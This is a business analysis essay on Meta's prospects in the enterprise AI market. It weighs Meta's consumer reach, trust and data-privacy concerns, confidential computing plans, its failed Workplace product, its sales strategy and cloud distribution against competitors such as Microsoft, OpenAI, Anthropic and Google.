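Meta already had its social networks, advertisers and data in 2025, and it gave its models away. If those assets were enough to win business customers, Llama should have done better. Spending figures understate the use of a free model, but the 9% was an estimate of use. Both surveys came out before the first Muse model, so they may be better evidence about Llama than about Meta's prospects now. Still, in November 2026 the three companies at the top of the table also made the three highest-ranked models on the Intelligence Index, so businesses still have the most obvious reason to choose a competitor, which is that its models rank higher.

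Microsoft's experience is a better test of what reach is worth. It sells an AI assistant, Copilot, to companies that already use its office software, and it stores many of their emails and documents. In January 2026, more than two years after Copilot's launch, Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats among more than 450 million business subscriptions to that software, or about 3.3%. At the list price of $30 per seat a month, those seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year, so reach was worth a lot of money. But the share of subscribers with a paid seat was still small, even though Microsoft's data and reach are far more relevant to office work than Meta's.

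### A bank choosing agents for its staff

Suppose a bank wants agents to prepare applications for business loans. An agent would collect a company's accounts and tax returns, compare the figures, look up past payments and draft a memo. A loan officer would then make the decision. Before buying such a system, the bank would need answers to several questions:

- **Confidentiality.** Who can read the loan files, and can the supplier train on them?
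- **Permissions.** Can the bank stop an agent from opening files that the loan officer isn't allowed to see?
- **Records.** Can the bank show a regulator, years later, what the agent read and did?
- **Location.** Can it choose the country where the supplier processes the data?
- **Continuity.** Will the supplier still offer the product in five years, and can the bank move its work elsewhere if not?

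Meta's consumer data doesn't help with any of these, and the bank would probably want to keep it out of the loan files. If an agent used a borrower's Facebook posts, the bank might have to explain to a regulator why they had affected a loan decision.

WhatsApp's popularity can even be a problem. Since 2021, US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to keep business messages that employees sent on WhatsApp and other unapproved channels. A bank that has paid such a fine is unlikely to be reassured by its staff's familiarity with Meta's apps.

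Meta's best offer to a bank is probably Muse Spark Open. The bank could run the model on its own servers, without sending loan files outside the bank, and adapt it to its own documents. Customers can't do this with Anthropic's models or with the best ones from OpenAI and Google. However, the bank would have to provide its own safeguards and accept a weaker model. The offer doesn't depend on Meta's data or reach, since any company with a good open model can make it.

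### Would companies trust Meta with their data?

Meta makes almost all its money from ads targeted with personal data, so a company might well hesitate to give it confidential files. Some customers of Manus, an AI agent start-up that Meta bought for about $2 billion in December 2025, left because of the new owner. One was Seth Dobrin, who runs the AI company Arya Labs. He told CNBC that Manus had been his favourite AI platform but that he disagreed with how Meta used people's data, according to TelecomLive's *Sorry Mark Zuckerberg, customers of the company with Chinese roots you spent*. Karl Yeh, a consultant, also stopped using Manus and advised his clients to do the same.

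Two departures are weak evidence of what most companies think. But these people liked the product and left when its owner changed, so they objected to Meta itself, and better models would not have kept them.

China then ordered Meta to give up Manus, and Manus told users that it legally had to delete some of the data they had created since 29 December 2025. The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* reported that users had until 24 August 2026 to save their work. Meta had little choice, but a bank would still notice that customers could lose data because of a dispute between their supplier and a government.

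Meta's first answer to the distrust is its contract terms. In its *Data commitments* for the earlier Llama API, Meta promised not to use customers' prompts or the model's answers for advertising or to personalise its consumer products. Opper describes similar terms for the standard Muse API, under which Meta keeps prompts and answers only to check for abuse and doesn't train on them. Meta doesn't state how long it keeps them, and it may send the data to any region it uses, which would be a problem for a bank that needs the data to stay in one country.

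These promises have some value because a customer could sue if Meta broke them. The terms also look fairly ordinary for the industry. However, a customer can't easily check whether Meta is keeping its promises.

The Muse agent has the same problem. It runs on a virtual machine that other users' agents can't reach. But David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at MSL, told Wired that Meta could technically look inside, although its policies forbid it, SiliconANGLE reported. Meta can also use what people ask its models through the agent unless they turn this off, according to Axios.

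Meta plans to offer a "Confidential VM" that even its own staff can't open, and aimed to release it by the end of 2026. It would use a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a computer's processor. Such systems generally work like this:

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the owner of the computer sees only scrambled data.
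2. It produces a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. The customer's device compares the fingerprint with that of the version it expects. If anyone has changed the software, the two don't match.
4. Only then does the device send the key that unlocks the customer's data.

Deutscher adds that Meta plans a "continuous audit" so that users can verify the protection. This would be much better than a promise, because customers would no longer have to rely on Meta's good behaviour. But an agent has to send text to a language model, and if the model runs on ordinary servers, Meta could still read that text. A bank should ask whether the protection covers the model too.

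Meta has also hired people who know this field. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported in June that three co-founders of Virtue AI were joining MSL with members of their team. The start-up made tools that attack a company's AI systems to find weaknesses, and tools that block an agent's dangerous actions as it runs.

Relying on advertising doesn't stop a company from winning business customers. Google, like Meta, earns most of its money from ads, and many companies trust it with their email. But Google has sold software to companies for about twenty years, with separate terms for business customers, while Meta is only starting to build that kind of record. The $25 billion penalty over Cambridge Analytica, which Meta is appealing, has also put its worst privacy scandal back in the news just as Desai begins selling to businesses.

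### Workplace, and the new sales force

Meta has tried to bring its consumer products into offices before. In 2016 it launched Workplace, a version of Facebook for companies that competed with Slack and Microsoft Teams. Most employees already knew how to use Facebook, so Workplace should have benefited from Meta's reach if any office product could.

It had 7 million paying users by 2021. But Meta announced in 2024 that it would close the service to focus on AI, and customers lost access in 2026. PYMNTS's *Meta Is Coming for Enterprise AI* attributes the product's decline to worries about data security and its failure to connect with companies' other software.

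Microsoft included Teams with software that most companies already bought, and even Slack struggled against that, so Workplace's failure doesn't show that Meta can't sell to companies. But employees' familiarity with Workplace did not make up for its weak security or poor integration, and a bank would ask about both again. Companies that had to move their staff off Workplace also have reason to wonder how long Meta will support its next office product.

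Large companies installing an AI system usually need help to connect it to their databases, clean up the data, set permissions and train staff. According to PYMNTS, the leading suppliers were preparing in the spring of 2026 to provide this help. OpenAI had set up a subsidiary with more than $4 billion to place engineers inside companies, Anthropic had formed a similar venture with Wall Street firms, and Google was building its own team. Salesforce, which makes software for sales departments, had committed to 1,000 such engineers.

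Meta planned a unit called Enterprise Solutions. According to PYMNTS, which cites The Information, Naomi Gleit wrote in a memo that product managers would lead the work with each customer, data engineers would prepare the customer's data, and software engineers would connect Meta's products to the customer's systems. Gleit wanted the team to develop "repeatable playbooks and tooling" so it could serve more companies.

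That ambition matters because this kind of work grows slowly. If Meta had 500 engineers in teams of five, and each team spent six months with a customer, they could serve 200 companies a year. Meta can switch on an agent for a million shops through its apps, but it can't install loan systems that way.

Consulting firms could help Meta sell to large companies. The Information's *Meta Plans Sales Team, Consulting Partnerships to Win Over Big Companies* reported in November that Meta was building relationships with consultancies and systems integrators, the firms that connect a company's software, and had begun to form a sales organisation for small and midsize businesses. This division seems sensible, since Meta already has many small customers and large ones trust consultancies. But the consultancies also work with Meta's competitors and have no obvious reason to recommend Muse unless it suits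 the client.

Desai's experience should help, though Meta has hired an executive from the industry for this work before. In late 2024 it chose Clara Shih, formerly of Salesforce, to lead an earlier business AI group. VKTR's *How Meta's Business AI Group Could Compete in the Enterprise Market* credited her record but warned about strong competitors and lingering privacy concerns. Two years later, Desai faces much the same problems, but he has far more to sell, because in 2024 Meta had no paid API or coding agent.

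### Selling through competitors' clouds

Many large companies prefer to buy AI from the cloud company that already stores their data, because their lawyers have approved the contract, their engineers have set up permissions, and the cost appears on an existing bill. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the three largest clouds, and all of them sell AI that competes with Meta's. Meta has no comparable cloud, though it plans to rent out computing power.

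In October 2026 Meta added terms for customers who use its models through an authorised outside cloud. According to ConductAtlas, the cloud company may tell Meta the customer's name, location, subscription, usage and billing details. Meta would therefore know who these customers are, which would help Desai's team offer them other products.

The arrangement could still weaken Meta's position. A cloud company decides how prominently to display each model, and its sales staff may favour models that the company makes or has invested in. But Anthropic sells Claude through all three of the largest clouds and had the highest share in Menlo's survey. The clouds also make money when customers run a competitor's model on their machines. Depending on them is a disadvantage for Meta, but it is unlikely to stop companies from choosing Muse if the model is good enough.

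### Would people bring the Muse agent to work?

Meta's reach might help indirectly if people use the Muse agent at home and then ask for it at work. iPhones and Dropbox entered companies this way. Employees used them for work before their companies approved them, and managers eventually bought versions they could control.

ChatGPT is the most relevant example. When OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it had a million business customers, it said that people's familiarity with ChatGPT made trials shorter and rollouts easier. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but a company plausibly spends less on training when its employees already know the product. If the same thing happens with the Muse agent, Meta's consumer reach would be worth much more in the business market than the loan example suggests.

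Only about 2.5 million people in the United States and Canada used the agent each day in October 2026, out of roughly 300 million adults. At that rate, a typical company with 1,000 employees would have about eight daily users. That is probably too few to persuade a manager to buy anything, although technology companies may have many more. Meta doesn't appear to have published how many people use the agent for work.

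People's enthusiasm for the Muse agent at home may also worry their employers' security teams. The agent is useful because it connects to email, calendars and websites, but an employee who connects a work account could give it customers' details without the company knowing. Security Arsenal's *Meta's Muse Personal AI Agent* (2026), published two days after the launch, described AI agents as the fastest-growing source of unmanaged risk for companies. Security Arsenal writes for network defenders, so it has reason to stress the danger. It acknowledged that nobody had found a flaw in the Muse agent or broken into it.

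Gartner's *Meta’s Manus Acquisition Reveals Why Prosumer-Built AI Agents Are Not Yet Ready* (2026), published in January after Meta bought Manus, raises a broader objection. It argues that developers design such agents for individual enthusiasts and change them quickly, which conflicts with companies' need for control. It warns managers not to assume that a popular agent is ready for company use. The Muse agent is newer and has better safeguards than many, including a record of its past and planned actions. But those safeguards let the user decide what the agent may do, and a bank would want to make that decision itself.

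Similar security concerns led Meta to ban OpenClaw, an open-source agent, from its own corporate networks. Other employers will probably treat the Muse agent the same way until Meta sells a version that lets them set the permissions, see the records and keep their data out of Meta's training.
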